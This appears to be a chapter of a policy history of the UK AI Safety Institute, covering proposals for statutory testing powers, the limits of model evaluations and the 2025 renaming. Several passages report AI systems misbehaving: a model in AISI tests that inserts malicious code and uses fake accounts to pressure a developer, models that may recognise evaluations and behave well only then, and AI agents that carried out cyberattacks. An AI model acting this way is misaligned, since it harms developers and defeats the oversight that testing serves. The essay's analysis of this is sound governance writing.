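BCS was still asking for professional standards three years later. In September 2026 its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a technology conference in Scotland that the AI industry needed to "professionalise" to give the public confidence that the technology was safe (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). Wheeler, who had moved to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, part of a series that began with the summit.

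Mittelstadt returned to the subject in October with Sandra Wachter, a colleague at the Oxford Internet Institute, in *AI's existential crisis* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026). They noted that AI companies were calling their own products a possible threat to humanity's survival. They argued that the public "funds and fuels" this technology and so should demand more than a promised boost to the economy. In 2023 Mittelstadt had mainly criticised governments for neglecting existing research, but he was now also asking what the companies owed the public.

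Hall became more critical of the companies and more favourable towards AISI. In April 2026, she told MPs that companies "cry wolf all the time" (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Anthropic had just described its new model, Mythos, as too dangerous to release, and Hall recalled that OpenAI had said much the same about a GPT model in 2019. She accepted that the companies were partly being careful, but thought they also wanted customers to feel they had to buy the product to keep up.

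Hall called AISI the best institute of its kind in the world and counted it as a gain from the Bletchley summit. She wanted Britain to build an industry that tests AI products before release. Companies could release anything they liked, she said, which was like "running an experiment that we cannot undo". She believed there was still time to work out how to measure safety because AI was not advancing as fast as the companies said.

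Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had signed the open letter in 2023, gave evidence beside her. He told the MPs that those with "supply-side interests", such as infrastructure companies, dominated the advice reaching the technology department. He thought talk of a global AI race distracted ministers from problems in health, social care and education that small British firms could help solve.

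Hall's view that there was still time became harder to defend within six months. By October, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) was describing reports that AI agents from American frontier companies had carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. These incidents fall far short of human extinction, but they strengthen Hall's case for testing before release.

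## The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan to give the AI Safety Institute legal powers

Six months after the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that Parliament give AISI the power to inspect AI models and to stop companies from releasing dangerous ones. It published the plan, *Safety first?*, on 17 May 2024, a few days before the next global summit, in Seoul. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* credits the plan to Davies, Strait and Birtwistle, who had all questioned the term "frontier" in 2023.

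The institute spent much of 2023 arguing about which harms the word "safety" should cover. It then asked whether AISI's methods could show that a product was safe. AISI mostly tested models, such as GPT-4, rather than the products people used, and it could test a model before release only if the company agreed. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle thought the tests revealed too little and the agreements with companies were already breaking down.

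### The research behind the plan

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle drew on conversations with dozens of people in industry, universities and civil society, and with experts on regulating medicines. The Ada Lovelace Institute published the fuller research two months later in *Under the radar?* (2024). For this report, Elliot Jones, Mahi Hardalupas and William Agnew reviewed the literature on testing foundation models and, around the start of 2024, interviewed 16 specialists. Four worked for companies that develop such models, four worked for independent testing organisations, and most of the others were academics.

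Sixteen interviews cannot show how common a view is in the field. But many of the interviewees had designed or run the kinds of test they criticised, and those who worked for AI companies had little reason to exaggerate the problems. A public research council funded the work, and officials from AISI's department commented on a draft.

The researchers found no agreed set of tests or definition of "evaluation". The two most common methods were benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark scores each model on a fixed set of questions. In one benchmark for gender bias, for example, testers tell the model that a man and a woman were late for a board meeting and ask which was the secretary. They then compare how likely the model is to give each answer. In red teaming, testers deliberately attack the model, as students at the Royal Society had tried before Bletchley. One interviewee thought testers had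 a clearer idea of what to look for with weapons than with discrimination, which can take many forms.

Thirteen of the 16 interviewees said that tests can show a model to be unsafe but cannot prove it safe. A tester who fails to get a model to explain how to make a poison, for example, may have asked the wrong question.

### How a well-tested model can become an unsafe product

The Ada Lovelace Institute gave three reasons why tests of a model cannot show that a product built on it is safe. To illustrate these reasons, suppose a council buys a chatbot that advises residents on which benefits they can claim. A small software firm built the chatbot on a well-known foundation model. In tests before its release, the model refused to help with weapons, showed little bias on a standard benchmark and answered most questions about British benefits correctly.

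Companies can game the tests by choosing ones they expect to pass, or by training a model on the questions testers will use, which raises the model's score without improving it. Test questions can also get into the training data by accident, because there is too much data for anyone to check it all. In the example, the benefits questions and their answers had been online for years. The model had learned them, and it does much worse when a resident describes her situation in her own words.

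Keeping the test questions secret would help, and AISI already keeps details of its methods confidential for this reason. But this secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether AISI's tests are any good.

The version that AISI tests may also differ from the one people use. A company usually adds filters that block certain questions and answers, and sometimes adds tools such as a search engine. Other firms may then fine-tune the model (train it further on their own material), which can unintentionally weaken its safety features. In the example, the software firm fine-tuned the model on thousands of council letters to make it sound official. The council's version no longer tells people to check important decisions with an adviser, as the tested version did.

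Davies, Strait and Birtwistle warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which AISI tests one version of a model and the public gets another. Routine updates could have this effect even if the developer didn't intend to deceive anyone.

The most basic problem is that safety depends on how people use a product. Engineers who test an aircraft engine know fairly well where it will operate, but a foundation model might be used in a toy or a tax office. Suppose a resident asks the council's chatbot how to challenge a decision to stop her benefits. It answers correctly, but the deadline comes near the end of a long reply, and she misses it when she reads the reply on her phone. The council closed its telephone advice line when it bought the chatbot, so nobody notices that she missed it.

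Everything the chatbot told her was true, so to find this fault researchers would have to watch residents using the chatbot and compare their results with those of people who saw a human adviser. Jones and his colleagues found very few tests even of the simpler question of whether people rely too much on what an AI system tells them.

Testers could reduce the first two problems by writing new questions and repeating the tests whenever a company changed its product. But better model tests could not have revealed the missed deadline.

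The argument is weaker for some of the dangers AISI was looking for, because a model that gives expert help with a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any product. Even for those dangers, one interviewee said, it was hard to tell whether a higher score on a weapons test meant a real increase in risk.

AISI had acknowledged the limits of its own tests in a February 2024 document, which the Ada Lovelace Institute quoted. AISI called safety testing a "nascent science" with almost no established standards. It wrote that its evaluations were "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety" and that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe".

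The Ada Lovelace Institute and AISI therefore largely agreed about what a test could show. The Ada Lovelace Institute's main disagreement was with the government's timetable. When it founded AISI, the UK government wrote that "the first step" was to understand advanced systems better, and that this knowledge would then inform regulation. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle wanted the next Parliament to legislate urgently.

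### The two remedies

The institute's first remedy was for AISI to test AI products in use, working with sectoral regulators, which enforce rules in one field such as medicines or finance. Together they would work out how to test whether a product was safe and did its job in its setting. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle suggested starting with systems the government was piloting, such as Red Box, and studying how they affected the officials who used them. Testing products in use would also extend AISI's work beyond the most advanced models, in line with the broad definition of safety the institute had argued for in 2023.

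For the council's chatbot, AISI could supply experts in testing models, and a regulator could supply experts in how claimants behave and what happens when they get bad advice. But it is not clear which regulator this would be, since the lawyers the institute commissioned in 2023 doubted that any would step in over such a chatbot. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle recognised the problem and wrote that the regulators must be "empowered and resourced", but that requirement makes their plan much bigger than a reform of AISI.

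The second remedy was a new law with two main powers. One would let AISI and the regulators compel companies to give them access to models, training data and documents, including estimates of energy and water use and information about labour practices. At the time, AISI usually tested a model by sending it questions through an API, a software connection that returns answers but gives no access to the training data. Davies, Strait and Birtwistle argued that this made it hard to judge whether a model had unforeseen dangerous abilities. With access to the training data, AISI could also check whether the test questions were in it.

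The other power would let AISI and regulators block the release of a model or product that appeared too unsafe, or remove it from the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute gave the example of voice cloning, which criminals were already using for fraud.

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle compared this with the regulation of medicines. A drug company has to meet a regulator's standards and provide evidence, such as clinical trial results, that its product is safe and works. Companies help decide what a trial should measure, but the regulator decides whether the drug goes on sale. The regulator will not approve a cancer drug that is harmless but doesn't work. Effectiveness matters for an advice chatbot too, because a useless one could do damage just by replacing people who gave good advice.

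The Ada Lovelace Institute compared the voluntary system for AI to testing drugs to standards set only by the manufacturer, with a regulator that could not refuse approval. It was right that AISI could not refuse approval, but the comparison was unfair about the standards, because AISI designed tests of its own. Companies did, however, control which models AISI could access and how.

The comparison also works better for products than for models. A drug company says which illness its drug treats and at what dose, and the trial tests that claim. But a foundation model has no single purpose, as the institute had stressed. An interviewee for *Under the radar?* suggested learning from aviation, where officials define safety for a particular type of aircraft rather than for aircraft in general. A regulator taking that approach could approve a chatbot for benefits advice, but could hardly approve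 the underlying model for every use.

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle expected the system to be expensive, based on other industries rather than a costing of their own plan. They wrote that established systems of safety regulation typically cost more than £100 million a year, and that the skills and computing power AI requires could push the figure higher. They suggested that fees or levies on AI companies might be necessary, as in medicines and finance.

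### What a decision to block a release would rest on

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle argued that tests of AI models were unreliable, but they also asked for a power that somebody would have to justify with evidence, possibly in court.

The institute's own research makes the tension worse. Jones and his colleagues ranked three ways officials could use evaluations by how workable they were in 2024. Exploration, where tests help a government decide which risks to worry about, was the most workable. Investigation, where a regulator tests a particular model because of a specific suspicion, came second. Licensing, where a company must pass a test before it can sell its model, came last. Interviewees did not think that evaluation results would meet the standard for legal evidence, though a bad result could justify a closer look at a company's data and records.

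A legal requirement could also make the tests less reliable, because a company that must pass a test to sell its product has a stronger reason to cheat. The researchers cited Volkswagen, which had fitted 11 million vehicles with software that cheated emissions tests.

Officials could block a release based on evidence of danger, which tests can provide. If testers show that a voice-cloning service will copy a stranger's voice from a short recording without checking that the stranger agreed, officials do not need a complete theory of AI safety to act. This would work for clear and serious dangers, but most cases would be less clear, and tests can wrongly mark a model as dangerous. Somebody would also have to decide how much risk is too much, which the researchers called a political question.

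Another way is to make companies prove that their models are safe, as with medicines. The institute's 2023 report *Safe before sale* proposed an approval stage for foundation models, in which developers would have to submit evidence of safety from their own tests and from outside audits. But if no existing test can show that a general model is safe, an honest regulator would have to refuse every model. More probably, it would lower the standard until companies could meet it, and approval would become a formality that gave the public false confidence.

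A more promising answer is that evaluations would be only part of the evidence. Jones and his colleagues used the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes, and a disaster happens only when the holes line up. The safeguards they listed for AI included checks on training data, tests of the model and of each particular use, legal audits, compulsory reports of serious incidents, and monitoring after release.

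The model test would have missed the fault in the council's chatbot, but a trial with 200 residents or a rule requiring councils to report complaints might have revealed it. Much of this evidence appears only once people are using a product, so it is a better basis for withdrawing a product than for stopping its release.

The United States has a precedent for acting at that later stage. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and made it delete its models, because the technology was racially biased. The regulator could look at what had happened in Rite Aid's shops.

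Davies, Strait and Birtwistle also argued that the powers had to come before better tests. Regulators in other industries can set standards because they decide what goes on sale, they wrote, and without that leverage AI companies would keep developing the tests that suited them. Interviewees confirmed that car, aircraft and drug regulators had improved their tests over time. This is a good argument for starting before the science is complete, but it leaves open what an official should do in the first year when a company is waiting for a decision on its model and she does not trust the test.

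The power to block a release needs more justification than the power to demand access. Poor tests are a reason to give testers more access, since they will probably do better work if they can see the training data and documents, and a mistaken request does a company relatively little harm. A mistaken decision to block a release could do the company great harm and would also deprive people of something useful. The case for blocking is strongest for products with a known use, and for general models that give clear help with mass killing.

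### Whether companies would stay in the British market

The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that Britain could make access a condition of operating in the country, "a market of nearly 70 million people". This implied that companies would comply rather than lose so many customers, but Davies, Strait and Birtwistle offered no evidence about how they would respond.

Companies would probably not leave Britain over access alone. Four had already voluntarily promised to let AISI test their models, so a legal duty to do the same would add little to their costs. But if approval took half a year, a company might launch a model late in Britain, or skip it and wait for the next one. Interviewees told Jones and his colleagues that new models might appear every few months, and that test results were sometimes out of date by the time they were ready.

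Companies would probably resist a demand for training data more strongly. One interviewee said that companies used to describe their data in detail but had become secretive, apparently because of lawsuits over intellectual property. A company that feared being sued might delay a British launch rather than hand over a record of everything it had copied.

Davies, Strait and Birtwistle wanted Britain to align its rules with those of the United States and the European Union. Alignment would help because few companies could ignore all three markets.

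The smallest companies might have the most trouble. One expert told the researchers that a model was never used because nobody could audit it for bias. A law could exempt small companies or charge large ones more.

The threat of losing customers also has little force when a model is free to download, as Meta's Llama 3 was. A regulator could stop a British company from selling a product built on such a model, but it could not recall the copies already on people's computers.

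### What AISI has achieved without legal powers

In May 2024 the voluntary system looked weak. *Safety first?* reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access to their latest models that it had requested. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

AISI published its first results in the same month, covering models that were already publicly available. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* says the institute tested these models in April to see whether they could help with cyberattacks, what they knew about chemistry and biology, how strong their safeguards were and how well they could act on their own.

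AISI's access to models soon improved. By the time *Under the radar?* came out in July, Anthropic had reportedly shared its newest model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with AISI before release, though the researchers thought it unclear whether other companies would do the same. The AI Security Institute now lists testing leading systems before release first among its activities. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) judged that AISI had secured access through partnerships with the leading companies, and described AISI's team as the largest in the world working on the science of AI safety.

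Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. This is much more than readers of the Ada Lovelace Institute's May 2024 description of the system would have expected.

It also supports an argument for keeping the system voluntary. A company may be more willing to show unfinished work to a friendly expert than to an official who can stop the launch, and faults are easier to fix when testers find them early. But a count of vulnerabilities does not show how many the companies fixed, or whether any company would have delayed a valuable product because AISI was worried. The Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint was about companies that would not delay, and an adviser without powers can only respond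 to them by publishing what it knows.

AISI's later results also supported the Ada Lovelace Institute's doubts about testing. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* reported that in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve it.

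The test exposed dangerous behaviour that a list of questions was very unlikely to have revealed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they could tell they were being evaluated.

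In 2024 the institute worried about companies that train models to pass tests. But even when a company is honest, a good result means little if the model can recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Legal access to training data might help testers investigate this, but a law could not solve the problem.

Ministers became less definite about legislation. In March 2025 an MP asked about giving AISI regulatory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate on the most powerful models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Four months later, when asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark made no such promise and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parallel Parliament also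 records that Baroness Lloyd gave the House of Lords a similar answer in October 2025.

Regulating AI at the point of use is close to the Ada Lovelace Institute's first remedy, provided regulators have the money and powers they need. It does not answer the case for the second remedy, because it applies only after a company has released a model.

The AI minister Kanishka Narayan was a little more open to a law in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had got out of control. He told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to require testing before release if this seemed likely to help, according to IT Pro's *Reports*. He added that Britain's early access to frontier models was "really, really unique", and that only the United States had anything like it. Others' 2026 proposals for a British AI law went further.

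### The 17 days without access in 2026

Within weeks, that access was in doubt. On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had for the first time missed out on testing an Anthropic model before its release. The model was Mythos 5.1, a successor to the one that had used fake accounts.

A wider reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, wrote that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The stated aim was to ensure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official said, "Because they're American companies and this has been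 our policy". Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. Developers could again give AISI early access without defying the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

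Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic's models, since AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, more than a month before the reversal. The reversal allowed the companies to share their models but did not require them to, so AISI was again relying on their goodwill, as it had in the summer.

The episode supports the institute's claim that voluntary access is fragile, though for a reason that Davies, Strait and Birtwistle had not discussed. They had expected companies to cause difficulty by protecting their commercial interests, but in 2026 a request from a foreign government interrupted the tests.

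It is much less clear that the institute's law would have prevented this. A duty to give AISI access works well against a company that is merely reluctant, but Anthropic would have faced a legal duty in Britain and a request from its own government. The British duty might have given the company a respectable reason to refuse a mere request, but the White House could have responded with a ban. Earlier in the year it had placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, the subject of iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. An American company that had to break either American or British law would almost certainly break British law.

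A power to block releases would be harder for Washington to defeat, because Britain decides what companies may sell in Britain. If AISI could not test a model, ministers could keep it off the market. In this case, Anthropic was not yet offering Mythos 5.1 to British customers, so there was no release to block. If it had been, ministers would have had to choose between accepting an untested model and denying it to British organisations, including those that might use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Security experts had objected to the American export controls for the same reason, saying they left defenders at a disadvantage.

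Supporters of a voluntary system can point out that access returned without a new law. A delay of a few weeks may also matter little when the model is not yet on sale in Britain, but it would be serious if a dangerous model were about to reach British users, and a government that relies on persuasion cannot know in advance how long persuasion will take. Ministers seem to have drawn a similar lesson. On the day of the reversal, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation.

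Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, argued instead that AISI should depend less on early access and do more work that nobody can take away from it. For example, it could help set standards for British companies that test AI systems, particularly systems used in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could then certify the companies that met them. They accepted that this would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit, and warned against spreading its technical staff too thinly.

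This proposal partly resembles the institute's first remedy, although Cavanaugh and Camilleri gave private testing companies a larger role and regulators a smaller one. Both would direct more attention to AI that British organisations already use. AISI needs a company's permission, and now perhaps the US government's, to test an unreleased American model. It could have watched residents use a benefits chatbot in a council office throughout the 17 days without the White House's agreement.

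## Research on social harm inside the AI Safety Institute, and the 2025 change of name

Government researchers had AISI's first tests for bias ready for the Bletchley summit, slightly before AISI itself existed. Over the following year AISI set up a team to study how AI affects society and offered grants for outside research on the same subject. In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Much of its social research continued, including large experiments on how well chatbots change people's political opinions, but its blog lists no study of bias after the renaming.

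### The tests for bias and the team behind them

In November 2023 Matt Clifford told MPs that a model had given less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) gave the details three months later. Researchers had invented profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and asked a model to play the part of a friend and recommend a career. They varied the teenager's sex and the parents' jobs. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat in 93% of its answers and a historian in 4%. When the parents were less affluent, those figures were 13% and 74%.

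AISI tested career advice because many earlier bias tests had no obvious consequence for anyone, whereas a teenager who followed biased advice might earn less for life. But no real teenagers took part, and AISI published figures for only one example. It also repeated an academic experiment on image generators and found that newer models produced better pictures but kept the stereotypes. When asked for "a poor white person", some still produced mostly non-white faces. AISI noted that its summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust research.

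Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, led this work from February 2024. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) announced that Summerfield would be a research director and lead the work on societal impacts, one of four areas in which AISI would test models. Hogarth also wrote that Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics whom AISI had announced as a research director in October, would not take up the post, partly because she wanted to continue with her other projects, and that they would find other ways to work together.

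By then AISI had changed what it meant by societal impacts. In its founding document, the term had included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. In February 2024, AISI defined it as how interacting with AI affects people and what they use it for at home and at work. It planned to build on the careers test but focus particularly on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. AISI was therefore moving away from bias under a different government, a year before it changed its name.

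The model tests that the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in May 2024 did not cover societal impacts. Its social research that spring was a survey, conducted in March with the polling company Deltapoll, which asked 1,583 people in Britain how humanlike AI should be. Most thought that an AI system should disclose that it is not human and refrain from expressing emotions.

### Grants for "systemic" safety

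The government widened AISI's work more deliberately on 22 May 2024, when technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million in grants at the Seoul summit for research on "systemic AI safety", which aims to reduce the effects of AI on society as a whole and help institutions adapt to them. According to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, the programme was meant to "broaden the Institute's remit". For example, a project might try to limit the spread of fake images by changing the platforms that carry them instead of the models that make them.

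Two days earlier, in AISI's fourth progress report, Hogarth had written that many of the risks from AI would come from how people deploy a model in a particular setting rather than from the model itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* had made the same argument on 17 May. The two texts came out too close together for one to have prompted the other, but AISI had by now accepted, at least on paper, much of the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism of testing models alone. To address the problem, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to test products itself, alongside regulators, while AISI paid other people to do research.

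Labour won the general election that July and kept the programme. When applications opened in October, AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explained how the new research would fit with its existing tests of models. A test might show whether a model could help with a cyberattack, for instance, and systemic research would then examine how vulnerable critical infrastructure was to such an attack. AISI also wanted to know what could go wrong when schools, hospitals and banks used frontier AI, and wrote that this required an understanding of people and institutions as well as technology. It encouraged civil society experts to take part. Its suggested topics included misinformation and changes to the labour market but not bias, though the list was open-ended.

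The first phase was worth £4 million of the £8.5 million, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. More than 300 teams applied. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20 projects to receive up to £200,000 each. The government had planned to award the first grants in February 2025, according to DSIT's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. AISI announced them on 3 April, seven weeks after it changed its name.

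AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the 20 projects. Several went to researchers who study people and institutions as much as technology:

- Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London would study how workplaces can counter systemic risks from AI.
- Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute would study AI-generated disinformation during security incidents, and how to reduce the risk of public disorder.
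- Brian Sheil, Jennifer Schooling and Maya Indira Ganesh, of Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin universities, would work on the ethical and sociotechnical safety of AI in the public sector.
- Shoaib Ehsan, Jack Stilgoe and Michael Milford, of Southampton, UCL and Queensland University of Technology, would study the privacy risks of models that can work out where a photograph was taken.
- Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham would develop ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them.

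Other projects were more technical, including one on AI agents that control a computer's operating system and another on agents in telecoms networks. Some of the money was for teaching union workers about the risks of AI, which was closer to the 2023 open letter than to anything AISI did in its first year. None of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination, although researchers studying AI in the public sector would find the subject hard to avoid.

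These grants are the best evidence that AISI took on part of the wider agenda before 2025. But £4 million was small next to the £100 million the Taskforce had started with, and next to the £27 million that AISI and its partners later committed to a programme on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The AI Security Institute announced 60 projects under that programme in February 2026.

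### The researchers who took part

Shahar Avin, a researcher on existential risk, ran the grants programme with Summerfield while on secondment to AISI from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which announced his appointment. His role is evidence against seeing the two sides of the 2023 argument as separate camps, because the programme funded research on workplaces, misinformation and public services.

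Summerfield said in the government's announcement that society needed to think carefully about how to adapt its infrastructure "for a new world in which AI is embedded in everything we do". Helen Margetts, who directed the Turing's work on public policy, said in the same announcement that AI was profoundly changing "the information environment", and with it social life, the economy and democracy. Both were mainly explaining why the programme mattered, not why they had chosen to work with AISI. But Margetts, who also works at Oxford, later helped to write both of AISI's big studies of persuasion, which deal with AI's effect on the information environment.

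The Turing's role was unusual, and more specific than anything the government had promised it at AISI's launch. In May 2024 the government named it as a partner in delivering the grants, and by April 2025 its own staff held one. In October 2025 it published research with AISI and Anthropic on how attackers can corrupt a model by tampering with its training data.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's contribution was more modest. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim report of an international review staffed by AISI, thanks the institute and the Turing for their feedback. The report came out on the same day as *Safety first?*, so the Ada Lovelace Institute was helping with AISI's work while campaigning to change it.

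Outside researchers could widen AISI's agenda only to a limited extent, because AISI made the final decision on which subjects to fund. A university team with a grant could still choose its methods and publish criticism.

### February 2025

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would have a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier AI.

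In the same press release, Kyle promised that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". Hogarth, still AISI's chair, added that its focus "from the start has been on security".

Ten days later Kyle explained the decision to Parliament. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Kyle (2025) repeated that AISI would not focus on bias. He was slightly gentler in a written ministerial statement the same day, writing that AISI's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that the new name reflected the priorities its team had "always focussed on".

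The promise that nothing would change and the announcement about bias can both be true only if AISI was already not working on bias, which was roughly the case by early 2025. AISI had published its careers test a year earlier, its first round of model results did not cover bias, and it did not ask for research on bias in its grants. Kyle could fairly say that few people at AISI would have to stop their work.

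But "always" is historically inaccurate. Government researchers demonstrated bias to ministers and company executives at Bletchley, and AISI's founding document promised tests for discrimination. Hogarth himself had written in February 2024 that AISI's first major project was the "sociotechnical evaluation" of frontier models. The government was also dropping a public commitment, regardless of what AISI's staff were working on at the time. Campaigners who wanted AISI to study discrimination could no longer cite its remit to ministers.

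Kyle told Onwurah that the change was in line with "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but cited no evidence of what the public expected. Diplomacy may have mattered more, since Britain had joined the United States that same week in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. It was also odd for the government to rule out work on freedom of speech, which was never part of AISI's remit in its founding document.

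Loss of control remained part of AISI's work under the new name. Kyle warned in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. People worried about extreme risks therefore kept nearly everything they had won in 2023, while those worried about discrimination lost the one commitment that had clearly been theirs.

### Three different complaints

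Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope. He said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that this could leave unaddressed "a whole range of harms" the government had promised to deal with through AISI. He thought it unclear whether the government still had a plan for them. He also mentioned scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn public opinion against AI.

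That last point addressed the government's own priorities. Kyle wanted the public to trust AI so that the economy would grow, and Birtwistle was suggesting that another scandal over benefits or exam results might damage that trust more than a cyberattack would. This is a reasonable guess, though he offered no figures on public opinion. His complaint about scope is more convincing about what had been promised than about what research was lost, because he was speaking of bias in "AI applications" and AISI had rarely tested applications of any kind.

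The fact-checking charity Full Fact also objected. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, told The Independent that the change was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". He worried that the largest internet platforms would be left to decide what data companies use to train their models.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, focused her criticism on AISI's partnership with the defence laboratory and did not mention bias. She took the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI. She argued that frontier models are vulnerable to cyberattack and that an adversary could extract sensitive data from them, so using them for defence could itself endanger national security.

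Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that AISI might investigate these risks, but feared that it would examine the systems superficially and declare them fit before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be "insulated from industry partnerships". The government had just announced such a partnership, an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, in the same press release as the new name. A different government unit had negotiated the agreement, but that unit and AISI belong to the same department, and AISI tests Anthropic's models.

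Khlaaf's statement asked for more security work, and for a more demanding kind, so a focus on "security" did not necessarily conflict with what the critics of 2023 wanted. AISI evidently took her seriously as a researcher, since it had cited her work on assessing AI risks when it invited grant applications.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, also criticised the government, but because it thought AISI was too concerned with risk under either name. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti, the Center's head of digital policy for the UK and EU, proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would collect and share the best ways to use AI. She argued that China, France and the United States were concentrating on adoption, while Britain was drawing attention to its own "limited relevance".

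Bhatti agreed with Kyle that little had changed, because AISI's focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks". This is probably about right, since a minister and one of his critics agree on it and AISI's publications up to then mostly support it. But Bhatti also thought AISI would stop considering disinformation. The government had not announced this, and seven weeks later AISI gave the Turing its grant to study disinformation.

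### Who would now watch for bias

The government answered Birtwistle's question about a plan only in the letter and the written statement. Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination", and through its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that AI systems work as they should).

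Neither the competition for solutions nor the work on assurance does what AISI had promised to do. The competition helps organisations that already want to make their systems fairer, and assurance gives careful companies better ways to check their products. Kyle did not name anyone in either document who would check before a model's release whether, for example, it gives poorer teenagers worse career advice, or who would make the company act on the problem.

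There is a decent case for leaving research on social harm to organisations other than AISI. Universities can test a model for bias as soon as it is on sale, without any secret knowledge, and AISI's own experiment with image generators repeated university work. Few organisations besides AISI can safely test whether a model helps with a biological weapon. A government with a limited number of experts might sensibly keep them for work that nobody else can do.

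The problem with this argument is that AISI sees some models before the public does, and university researchers mostly do not. A test like the one on careers also takes little work, because it only involves asking a model the same question many times with small changes. If AISI already has a model for a fortnight to test it for cyberattacks, it could run a few thousand questions about teenagers as well with little extra effort.

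Kyle's phrase "deciding what counts as bias" suggests a better reason for keeping AISI out of the issue. Some differences in how a model treats people are plainly unfair, but others are politically contested, and a body that wants to work closely with governments of every kind may prefer not to judge those. Yet AISI has never avoided contested judgements altogether. For example, its researchers who study manipulation have to decide when persuasion stops being legitimate.

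### The experiments on persuasion

AISI's largest published work on a social question since the renaming is about persuasion, which was part of its original remit. The new name changed little for some of the staff, who began collecting data for the first of two studies in December 2024, when it was the AI Safety Institute, and finished in May 2025, when it was the AI Security Institute.

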